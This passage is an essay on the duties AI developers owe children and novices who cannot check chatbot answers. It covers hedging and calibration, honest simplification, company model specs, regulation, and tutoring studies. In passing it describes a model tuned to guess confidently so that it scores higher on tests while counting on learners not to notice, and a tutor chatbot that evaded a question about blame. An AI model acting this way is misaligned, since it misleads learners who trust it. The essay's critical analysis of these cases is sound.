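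The change gives the memorials part of what they asked for. They wanted platforms to remove unlabelled AI content and cut off the income of accounts that distort history, but Meta still allows pictures of invented Auschwitz victims if they are labelled. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce even the labelling rule, since it has repeatedly failed to remove far more disturbing AI videos. It is too early to tell, but repeating Possin's count in a few months would show whether the share of labelled fakes has risen above a third. Meta's own figures would be less informative, because Meta counts a label as viewed whenever it appears on the screen (*Labeling AI Content*).

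## What AI developers owe users who cannot check

When Meta labels a picture as AI-made, viewers still have to work out for themselves whether it is accurate. An expert can often do this, but a novice usually can't. That is one reason to think that the companies that build AI models owe novices more care than they owe users who can catch a mistake. The argument goes like this:

1. A novice who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject depends on the answer, because the novice has no way to judge it.
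2. The developer invites this dependence by offering the chatbot as a way to learn.
3. The developer can foresee that some answers will be wrong and that novices will believe them.
4. The developer can prevent more of the harm, at a lower cost, than the novices can.
5. Anyone who invites dependence, can foresee the harm and can reduce it most cheaply ought to do so. Developers therefore owe extra care to users who cannot check.

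Even experts routinely depend on other people for knowledge. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so each had to take most of it on trust. He concluded that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think someone else does.

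A child who believes ChatGPT because it sounds fluent does not have a good reason of this kind. A developer could supply one by publishing how often its model is wrong on the questions children ask. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that a trustworthy expert must be honest, competent and careful, and have a realistic sense of what they don't know. ChatGPT did badly on the last point when it gave Waddington true and false answers about *Der Giftpilz* with the same confidence.

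Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them, which makes it easier to assess the claim that developers invite dependence. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never offered to keep time for them. Using a language model is probably more like relying on Kant's walk than trusting a friend. But the company that sells the model can invite trust, and OpenAI did so in August 2026 when it launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this version as designed to help teenagers learn and "use AI with confidence".

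ChatGPT is open only to people aged 13 and above, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. But developers can foresee that younger children will use these products or similar ones, since nearly half of the 9- and 10-year-olds in the EU Kids Online survey had recently used generative AI.

Baier also proposed testing whether a relationship of trust is decent by asking if it would survive each side finding out what the other relies on. Suppose a developer tunes a model to guess because guessing raises its test scores, and relies on novices not noticing the wrong guesses. A pupil who found this out would have good reason to stop trusting the model, so the relationship fails Baier's test.

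The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that there is a case for making whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply bear its cost. When a chatbot gives wrong answers, whether that is the developer depends on how many people ask the question. If a million pupils ask why Rome fell and each spends two minutes checking the answer, they spend about 33,000 hours in total, while historians could review a sample of the chatbot's answers in a few days. But if only three people ever ask a question, the developer is unlikely to know the right answer either, and the best it can do is train the model to express uncertainty.

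### Teachers, textbooks and toys

Among people who already have duties to learners, teachers are the closest match for a chatbot that answers a child's own questions. Under England's Teachers' Standards, teachers should know their subjects securely and address misunderstandings. Courts have been reluctant to enforce duties like these. In 1976, a California court rejected a claim by Peter W., a young man who had finished high school reading at about the level of a 10-year-old. The judges saw no workable standard for good teaching and noted that many things outside school affect how well a child learns. Teachers' duties therefore depend mostly on training, inspection and employers.

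Publishers owe readers little under American law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A general-purpose chatbot seems closer to the encyclopedia, but one sold as a tutor is perhaps closer to the chart.

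Texas has long required publishers of the textbooks it adopts to guarantee that the books contain no factual errors. No chatbot developer could honestly give that guarantee, because the chatbot writes a new answer each time and nobody can read them all in advance. But a developer can improve a model for every user within weeks, while a textbook with a mistake may stay in a classroom for ten years.

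Toymakers have to plan for children who misuse their products. Safety rules ban small parts in toys for children under three, because toddlers put things in their mouths, and a printed warning does not excuse a toy plainly made for them. Britain's General Product Safety Regulations require all products to be safe in any normal or reasonably foreseeable use. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not be enough for a version made for teenagers, who are known to skip checking its answers.

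But these rules protect people from injury, and a false belief about Rome doesn't injure anyone. From 9 December 2026, new European product liability rules will treat software as a product, but they too compensate for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A child can also unlearn a mistake about Rome. It therefore seems right that developers, like toymakers, should have to account for how children really behave, but that their duties should be less strict.

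### Why did the Roman Empire fall?

Someone can accept that novices depend on chatbots and still doubt that developers owe them anything extra. At least three views of who owes what lead to different treatment of a 10-year-old who asks a chatbot why the Roman Empire fell.

The question is at least partly mistaken. In 476, an army commander called Odoacer removed the emperor in Italy and did not replace him, but the eastern half of the Roman Empire, ruled from Constantinople, lasted until 1453. Historians still argue about why the western half collapsed, and the German historian Alexander Demandt once collected 210 proposed causes. The usual explanations include civil wars, invasions and the loss of tax revenue from North Africa, and some historians add disease and a cooler climate.

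On one view, developers owe everyone the same accuracy. The developer then doesn't need to find out who is asking, nobody gets a worse answer because of a wrong guess about their age, and outsiders can test the model against one standard. But a 10-year-old who asks why Rome fell would get the same answer as an adult, which might be 600 words on tax revenue and federate troops. Even if every sentence were true, the child might learn nothing from it, or come away with only a vague idea that barbarians were responsible.

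Defenders of equal accuracy could reply that the developer owes everyone an equal chance of ending up with true beliefs, rather than the same words. This version is more attractive, but it is much harder to distinguish from the next view, because people who can't catch errors need a more accurate source to have the same chance as people who can.

On the second view, developers have a greater duty to users who are less able to check answers. In the earlier experiments, the statistics learners missed errors roughly ten times as often as the engineering students, so a developer would have to give the statistics learners a chatbot that was wrong about a tenth as often to protect both groups equally. No developer can do that on demand for every subject, so in practice the duty would also require the model to flag uncertain answers sooner.

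How much sooner depends on the cost of a mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an edition of the company's guidelines for its models that it has since replaced, ranks the possible outcomes from a confident right answer through a hedged right answer, no answer and a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong answer. Suppose that for an expert these outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, it is better to leave out the hedge when

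0.2 × *p* > 0.5 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 71 percent. A novice is less likely to notice either kind of wrong answer, so suppose they are worth −1 and −4 instead. The condition becomes 0.2 × *p* > 3 × (1 − *p*), and *p* has to be above about 94 percent. These values are invented, but both sets fit OpenAI's ranking. The ranking alone therefore doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it gives a child a plain answer.

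An answer can be so hedged that it teaches a child nothing, such as "many factors may have contributed to what some people call the fall of Rome". Historians have little doubt that the eastern half survived, or that nobody replaced the emperor in Italy. They mostly disagree about which causes mattered most. A model can state the agreed facts plainly and add one sentence about the dispute, which is also worth knowing. A developer would need evidence on how learners respond to hedging before choosing the wording.

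A second objection is that extra care for novices is paternalistic. That depends on the kind of care. A more accurate answer or an extra sentence about what historians dispute restricts no one, but a model does restrict users if it refuses to explain the role of civil war because they seem young, or gives an adult beginner a children's version without being asked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning in the current edition against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The developer can avoid much of the problem by having the model offer a longer version and provide it to anyone who asks, including a 10-year-old who has read six books about Rome.

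A heavy duty could also backfire, because a company that fears blame for every mistake may exclude children altogether. The 10-year-old would then probably ask a worse chatbot or watch an AI-made video, so the exclusion would not protect the child from errors.

The third view puts the duty mainly on schools, parents and platforms. They know the child, or at least chose the product, while the developer may see only one typed sentence. A teacher can also ask the child a week later why Rome fell and correct any mistakes. This helps, since students in the film experiments did much better after being told exactly which details were false. There is also reason to be wary of letting a few companies decide how children everywhere understand the past.

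This works fairly well if the child asks in class during a unit on Rome, but badly at home with a parent who knows little about Odoacer. Many parents are novices too. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, says that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Schools are not always a safeguard either, as the history teacher in Malta showed.

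In *AI-Generated Misinformation and Children*, Talukder (2026) calls existing safeguards "uneven and underdeveloped" and wants people in education, technology and policy to share the work with caregivers. This is sensible, but each party may assume that another has checked the answer. Dividing the work by what each can do would be clearer. Only the developer can make the model more accurate or train it to express uncertainty. A company that builds a school app on the model can instruct it to use the class's textbook, and a teacher can find out what pupils believe after using the app.

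The view that developers owe more to users who are less able to check answers works best for the Roman case, as long as it requires better answers rather than fewer. Schools and parents also have duties, but these come after the child has read the answer.

### When a simplification is honest

In *The Process of Education* (1960), the psychologist Jerome Bruner proposed that teachers can teach any subject to a child of any age in some intellectually honest form. An answer about Rome for a 10-year-old has to leave out nearly everything historians know, but on this view it need not deceive the child. One test of whether a simplification is honest is whether later lessons could extend it without reversing it.

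| Simple answer | What the pupil learns later | Effect on the simple answer |
|---|---|---|
| Barbarians destroyed the Roman Empire in 476. | The eastern half lasted until 1453. | Reversed |
| The western half lost land, money and soldiers until it fell apart. The eastern half lasted almost a thousand years longer. | Why the west lost them, and why the east did not | Extended |
| You can't take 5 from 3. | Negative numbers | Reversed |
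| If you have 3 apples, you can't give away 5. | Negative numbers | Extended |
| Electrons circle the nucleus of an atom like planets. | Electrons have no fixed paths. | Reversed |
| An atom has a tiny nucleus with electrons around it. | Where the electrons are likely to be | Extended |

The accurate versions are only slightly longer, so writers usually choose the false ones because they are familiar, not because they are simpler. A language model's training data probably contains "the fall of Rome in 476" far more often than any careful alternative, so a developer may have to train the model specifically to avoid such shortcuts.

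The test should count a later correction as a reversal only if pupils have to give up conclusions they drew from the simple version. Counting every correction would make it too strict. "The last western emperor lost his throne in 476" needs a small correction, because Julius Nepos still claimed the title from Dalmatia until 480, but a 10-year-old is unlikely to draw any conclusion that depends on this. Newton's law of gravity is a more important case. Einstein's theory replaced it, but a pupil who learned Newton's law can still use it to calculate how long a ball takes to fall.

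Some writers defend simplifications that fail the test. Terry Pratchett, Ian Stewart and Jack Cohen, in *The Science of Discworld* (1999), call them "lies-to-children", meaning false statements that prepare a child for a better explanation later. The planetary picture of the atom helps pupils see that most of the mass is in the middle. But a chatbot can give the same help by saying "you can picture it a bit like planets, though electrons don't really follow paths". A teacher who leaves out that warning can often correct the picture the following year, but a chatbot developer usually can't tell whether anyone will.

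The test also misses some omissions. If a chatbot answers that Rome fell because foreign armies invaded, later lessons about civil war and taxes will only add to this answer, but until then the child may believe that foreigners were the whole explanation. So one should also ask whether the missing fact would change what the learner concludes. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec similarly defines lies of omission as deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Leaving out the survival of the eastern half would change a learner's understanding that much, but leaving out most of Demandt's 210 causes would not. The SchoolAI chatbot that played Anne Frank made a material omission when it avoided the question of blame.

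Honesty also has to be judged by what experts knew at the time. A teacher who described Neanderthals as hunched in 1930 was not deceiving anyone, because many scholars believed it. Repeating the description is harder to excuse in a chatbot in 2026, because scholars have since rejected it.

### What the written rules require

None of the main documents gives the 10-year-old an enforceable right to a correct answer about Rome. Some address accuracy and one is binding law, but that law barely covers ordinary factual answers. The table shows the position in December 2026, including the standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which apply in England, and UNICEF Innocenti's *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025).

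| Document | Does it cover factual accuracy for learners? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, as part of honesty towards all users | No, it is company policy |
| OpenAI's principles for under-18s | Not directly, as they concentrate on safety | No, they are company policy |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, as part of honesty towards all users | No, it is company policy |
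| Department for Education standards | Partly, through limits on misleading users and on unjustified confidence | No, but they cite laws that are |
| UNICEF guidance | Accuracy is not one of its ten requirements | No |
| EU AI Act | Not for ordinary chatbot answers | Yes |

#### The companies' own principles

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to ensure that all their factual claims are correct. A model that lacks confidence should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. In one example, the question is how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" is a good answer, but "127" is a violation because it is more precise than the model's knowledge.

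Under the same edition, the need for hedging depended on how uncertain the model was and how much harm a wrong answer could do, from embarrassment to financial loss or injury, but not on whether the user could catch the error. A wrong cause for the fall of Rome would count as low-stakes, even though a child is very unlikely to notice it. The instruction to express uncertainty was also only a guideline that the context of a conversation could override, whereas overriding the instruction on accuracy took an explicit request.

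The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and considers them similar in practice.

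The Model Spec is a statement of OpenAI's aims for how its models behave, though OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework". OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes, and a pupil who gets a wrong answer can't use it to claim anything from the company.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers as teenagers, and to be transparent. The areas that call for extra care include self-harm, sexual role-play, dangerous activities and eating disorders, but not wrong answers to homework. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers, so OpenAI owes them the same accuracy as it owes adults.

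OpenAI says the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are designed to reduce exposure to content that may be "harmful or developmentally inappropriate". Users get this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the company's age prediction system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI has also added learning features meant to build understanding instead of just providing answers. One detects when a teenager tries to take a shortcut on homework and steers them towards working step by step. This could help pupils think, but a step-by-step explanation can be wrong too. Common Sense Media had not yet tested the product when it published its questions about the launch. Its first question was how well the product supports learning.

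Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to admit when it doesn't know, and to avoid creating false impressions, whether through false statements or selective emphasis. A simplification is always selective, so whether it breaks this rule depends on the impression it leaves. Anthropic also discusses dependence in terms close to Hardwig's. People can reasonably rely on an encyclopedia or a doctor they can't check, but only if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is.

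This comes closer to recognising the novice's problem than OpenAI's list of reasons for hedging does. But it sets no error rate, and the company judges its own compliance. In an assessment of Claude, Common Sense Media (2026) concluded that accuracy "isn't guaranteed" and that web search does not reliably fix this. It also found that Anthropic leaves users responsible for not letting the model do their thinking. Claude's minimum age of 18 can't be relied on to keep children out, because the same assessment describes the age checks as unreliable.

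#### The English standards and UNICEF's guidance

The Department for Education's standards, updated in January 2026, are mainly for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges, so they would cover a classroom AI tutor but probably not the chatbot a child opens at home. Besides addressing harmful content, they say that products should not flatter, deceive or mislead learners, or show "absolute, or unjustified confidence". Products should also perform consistently as intended, and suppliers need solid evidence for their claims about them. But no standard sets a level of factual accuracy or requires suppliers to measure how often a product is wrong.

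One of the standards conflicts with OpenAI's advice. The department expects products to avoid phrases such as "I think", so that children don't treat software as a person. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's advice recommended that phrase for answers with a decent chance of being wrong. A tutor for English schools would have to express doubt another way, such as "historians disagree about this". That may be better anyway for questions about Rome, because it shows that the doubt is about the history. It doesn't help when historians agree and only the model's answer is uncertain, so developers would also need wording such as "this answer may be wrong".

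Under another standard, products should ask learners for some input before explaining, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. This suits a mathematics problem better than a child's first question about Rome, since a beginner who has never heard of Odoacer has nothing to attempt. The department allows exceptions, but only in specific cases such as reviewing prior knowledge. AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* explains that the department is working with the University of Oxford to collect practical examples of the standards. A history question would be a useful example.

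The standards are guidance, and most begin with "we expect". But the department's training materials, first published in June 2025, tell school staff that they should always follow the standards (Department for Education, 2025). Schools could therefore put pressure on suppliers by refusing to buy products that fall short. The laws that the standards cite are binding, but they cover other matters. The Online Safety Act deals with illegal and harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm, and other laws deal with personal data and discrimination.

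UNICEF's guidance, published in December 2025, is for governments and companies everywhere. Its ten requirements include safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, children's best interests and preparing children with the skills they need. The best-interests requirement could be interpreted to cover wrong answers. UNICEF's *AI for children* names AI-generated disinformation as a risk, but that term usually refers to deliberate falsehoods, so it fits the fake Holocaust photographs better than a chatbot's mistake about Rome. UNICEF says the guidance "calls on" governments and businesses to act. The guidance draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which binds the countries that have ratified it but does not directly bind AI companies. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has not ratified it.

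#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and regulators can fine companies that break it. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and some AI-made pictures and videos must be disclosed as such. These disclosure duties do not require an AI system's answers to be correct. The Act also prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, but a wrong answer about Roman history falls far short of that.

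The EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from "high-risk" systems. In education, these are systems that decide who gets into a school, assess what pupils have learned, determine the level of education they should receive or watch for cheating in exams. A chatbot that only explains why Rome fell is not high-risk under the Act. A tutor that tests a child and uses the result to choose the next lesson could be, but the requirement would mainly cover how accurately it assesses the child. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these educational systems until December 2027.

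## Tutors that admit doubt, say less or ask questions

Besides making a chatbot more accurate, developers can change how it presents its answers. Li and colleagues, whose statistics learners had missed most of the planted errors, tried two such changes in a follow-up study in April 2026. One version of their chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, and another gave shorter answers. The study was also quasi-experimental, and the learners were again studying a technical subject.

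Shorter answers helped learners catch errors that involved a logical fallacy. Suppose a tutor says that ice cream causes drowning because ice-cream sales and drownings rise together. The mistake is hard to miss in a two-sentence answer, but a beginner could easily overlook it in 400 words about correlation.

Learners with the shorter chatbot did not consult other resources any more often, though, and a factual error contains no faulty step of reasoning for them to find. The false statement "Julius Streicher wrote *Der Giftpilz*" is already very short, and nothing in it looks wrong. In history, shorter answers would probably help more with poor arguments about causes than with wrong names and dates. They also leave more out, so limiting the answer about Rome to two sentences may remove the one about the eastern half.

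Tutors also have reason to say less because they can overload learners. *EduWild* (2026) is a collection of 1,726 real conversations between adult learners and 217 chatbots that teachers had set up. In the 900 conversations that the researchers analysed, chatbots frequently overloaded learners, and they failed to follow the teacher's plan more often than they gave incorrect content. The researchers then added controls to the chatbots and tested them with 200 people who played students. The targeted faults fell by 65 percent, with the biggest reductions in overload and in asking several questions at once, though fewer faults don't guarantee that people learn more.

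Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that such warnings need to be more credible, and that learners need help to keep working on the subject when they use the chatbot less.

### A warning on every answer

A warning helps a learner find errors only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

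odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers hedged ÷ share of right answers hedged).

Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, so the odds that any one answer is wrong are 1 to 9. If the chatbot hedges on everything, it hedges on 100 percent of both wrong and right answers. The ratio of those shares is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the learner knows no more about any particular answer than before. If it instead hedges on 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 12 of the 90 right ones, the shares are 80 percent and 13.3 percent. Their ratio is 6, so the odds that a hedged answer is wrong rise to 6 to 9. The table uses these invented numbers to show what this means for a learner who has time to check 20 answers and starts with the hedged ones.

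| Hedging | Answers hedged | Wrong among hedged answers | Wrong among the rest | Errors found in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 100 | 10% | – | 2 on average |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 20 | 40% | 2.5% | 8 |

A constant warning may still persuade learners who think a chatbot is nearly always right to rely on it less, which is probably why Li and colleagues' learners adopted fewer wrong answers. But it casts the same doubt on right answers. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's failures became less willing to accept correct solutions, and something similar may explain the mixed effects on learning here.

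### Putting the model's confidence into words

Calibrated hedging means expressing more doubt where the model is more likely to be wrong. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models. Adding wording about uncertainty to the answers helped them judge accuracy better.

To do this, a developer must first estimate how likely each answer is to be right. One method is to run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.1 did on two of the physics questions, the wrong answer would appear certain.

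The developer then has to turn the estimate into words, and models are not reliable at this either. In Fortune (2026), researchers who studied what chatbots mean by words such as "likely" report that even with advanced reasoning, models don't always choose words that match the statistical data. A developer could partly avoid this by having ordinary software choose the phrase from a fixed list, for example "I may well be wrong about this" when the estimate is below 70 percent. The tutor could also name the detail it is unsure of, like the specific warnings in the film experiments: "Ernst Hiemer wrote the book, but check the publication date."

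In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words That Are Essential to Learning*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) also make an educational argument for admitting ignorance. They ask what type of thinking chatbots model for students when they avoid saying "I don't know". This is an opinion article, not an experiment, but the worry seems reasonable given how rarely people in the film-question experiments said "I don't know" once they had an AI answer.

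### What children choose for their own chatbots

Children may not want a hesitant tutor. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots in workshops. A three-level slider set the chatbot's confidence. At level 1 it used phrases like "I'm not sure, but", at level 2 it suggested verifying the answer, and at level 3 it stated the answer flatly. Another slider set transparency, or how openly the chatbot explained its limits and reasoning. The table gives the average final settings.

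| Age of builders | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The oldest group chose significantly less confidence and more transparency than either younger group. Age may not be the reason, because the teenagers took a weekly online course for six weeks while the 10- to 13-year-olds attended a two-day camp. There were also only 15 teenagers, and Ozturk and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

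Of the 34 hobby chatbots the 10- to 13-year-olds built, five were meant to give incorrect answers and another five to talk nonsense. One child who had built both a science chatbot and one meant to give false answers called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do".

This may just be a different use of the word. People call a car trustworthy if it starts every morning, and a chatbot that reliably gives wrong answers is trustworthy in the same sense. Another child set confidence and assertiveness very high for the chatbot that was meant to be wrong, and set confidence to medium for the school one so that it would accept corrections. That child clearly understood that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. But the builder's standard doesn't help anyone else, because a classmate who doesn't know that the chatbot is a joke can't tell that it is working as intended.

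The workshop software also planted hidden errors. When a child's instructions to the chatbot were vague or inconsistent, the software sometimes replaced a normal reply with a fluent false one, and it stopped once the instructions improved. One child added a rule that the chatbot should always double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may have helped only because it made the instructions specific enough to stop the planted errors. It might do very little in an ordinary chatbot, in which case the child would have gained confidence in it for a bad reason.

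### Tutors that ask instead of tell

A Socratic tutor asks questions that lead learners to work out the answer themselves. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested one on 400 American adults with low prior knowledge. To find them, the researchers asked volunteers to write an equation for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, with 200 feet of fencing and no fence needed on the river side, and excluded anyone who got it right (*x* + 2*y* = 200, for example).

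Participants then practised on three other fence problems. One group saw only the correct equation after each attempt. A second also got a general explanation, and a third got that explanation plus a few sentences from a language model about their own mistake. The last group talked to a tutor running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers gave this tutor the correct equation and told it to withhold the answer. If the participant hadn't found the equation after six replies, the tutor supplied it.

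In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500, which leaves out one side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed the amount of fencing, and then whether the gate took up the entire side or just part of it. The participant then wrote the correct equation, 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

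Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64 percent) this way. They had a lot of help, so the test afterwards is a better measure of what they learned.

| Feedback | Harder versions of the practised problems | Fence with a missing side | Problem combining several features | Practice time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
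| General and personal explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

On harder versions of the practised problems, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points above the average of the two groups that only read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit. But the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the Socratic group scored only 6 points above the group that read the general explanation. The Socratic tutor had no clear benefit on the other two kinds of problem.

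The Socratic tutor also took nearly twice as long. Other participants might have caught up by spending the extra six minutes on more problems, but the experiment didn't test this. However, people found the Socratic sessions less frustrating and more interesting than reading explanations, and less frustrated pupils may keep going for longer.

The tutor already had the right equation, which matters for learners who can't check answers. With a wrong equation, it could have led people away from correct answers. Questions also can't draw out a fact that the learner has never come across, such as the name Ernst Hiemer, so when a pupil first asks who wrote a book, the tutor has to give the answer or point to a source. A Socratic tutor could work well for the French students' fossil problem, because the rock layers were in front of them, and for a history lesson in which pupils compare two posters.

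### Students who want the answer

The participants in this trial had to talk to the tutor after each attempt, but pupils usually don't do so. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 American middle schools. The median pupil used it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made errors, and the gains in test scores were small.

Other studies of real use had similar findings. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) covers 500 conversations from four courses. Teachers had designed the tutors for sustained dialogue, but students mainly used them to get answers. Where the tutor was optional, students used it around deadlines. Where it was part of the course, they copied in assignment questions word for word and asked for solutions. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares tutoring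 benchmarks with 9,490 chats from real deployments and describes a mismatch. A tutor can score well on a test of how it guides students even if real students ignore the guidance.

These students may not be wrong to bypass the questions. A pupil who understands the method and wants to check one number doesn't need six questions. But a novice who bypasses them gets an ordinary chatbot's answer, with the same risk that it is false.

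### Four weeks with a persuasive chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) examines how people perform without a chatbot after it has told them the answers. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 adults judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and web search to persuade them of the right answers, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

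Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points with the chatbot. This compares judgements of the same items before and after the chatbot had argued for the answer, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. On the new items afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but this compares different items in different weeks. The two figures therefore do not measure a gain and a loss of the same skill.

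The second result is more worrying but less certain. The study had no group that did the same task for four weeks without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the fall. When participants judged items at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, they were only 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, and that difference could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that a month of being told the answers did not make people noticeably better at finding them on their own, and it is unclear whether it made them worse.

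Participants were poor judges of this. Rani and colleagues class 18 of the 67 as sceptics who grew more confident in the AI. One of them said in week 4 that it had taught them to compare many credible sources.

The chatbot was also unusually dependable because the researchers had removed the six news items, out of 55, that it misclassified. Pupils who came to rely on an ordinary chatbot in the same way would take in its mistakes too.

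The conversations provide only weak evidence on whether asking works better than telling. Participants did somewhat better at spotting fakes alone afterwards when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), but if anything they did worse while it was helping them. The researchers classified conversations by 21 strategies, so one or two correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. Participants did worse afterwards when the chatbot had asked how confident they were (−0.42). The questions were not randomly assigned, however, so the chatbot may have asked about confidence when people were already struggling.

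### Answers from the teacher

Learners have fewer errors to catch if someone gives the model the right answers first. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, tried this in an introductory statistics course in Munich. Seventy students sat a mock exam online. For each answer, the software gave GPT-4 the task, the scoring guidelines and the lecturers' correct solution, and GPT-4 wrote feedback.

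About 7 percent of the 2,389 pieces of feedback still contained errors. Each student received about 34 pieces, so the average student got two or three with something wrong. The researchers counted anything likely to mislead or confuse a first-term student as an error, and not all of the errors were outright false statements. One researcher, who grades the real exam, read every piece, and a colleague checked only those flagged as errors, so any errors the first reader missed would not have been counted.

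The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But the result shows that a model can have the correct answer and still wrongly explain the student's mistake.

### A tutor who reads each message first

A stricter check is to have a person read each of the AI's messages before the learner does. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi is an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. When pupils got a question wrong, some received a hint that Eedi had written in advance. Others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM. A human tutor could approve, edit or replace each LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

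The tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's messages with no changes or with changes of one or two characters, which usually meant removing an emoji. Most of their other edits were not about accuracy. The most common reason, at 44 percent of edits, was that LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had had enough. One tutor described children who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking deeper questions.

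| Support after a wrong answer | Right on the second attempt | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain. The researchers' 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The advantage over written hints is much more certain.

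The team also reports only five factual errors in 3,617 messages, or about one in 700. This figure isn't comparable with the much higher rate in Munich, because Herklotz and colleagues counted confusing explanations as errors, and a short question contains fewer claims that could be false than a paragraph of feedback does. The LearnLM team describes finding the five errors in a review of messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, which would not have caught mistakes in messages that tutors approved without noticing them. Expert tutors probably missed few mistakes in school mathematics, but the true number of errors could be higher than five.

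Even before the tutors saw its messages, LearnLM had a lot of help from Eedi, which gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer. The team warns that the trial is therefore limited evidence for subjects like history, where pupils have to interpret and argue.

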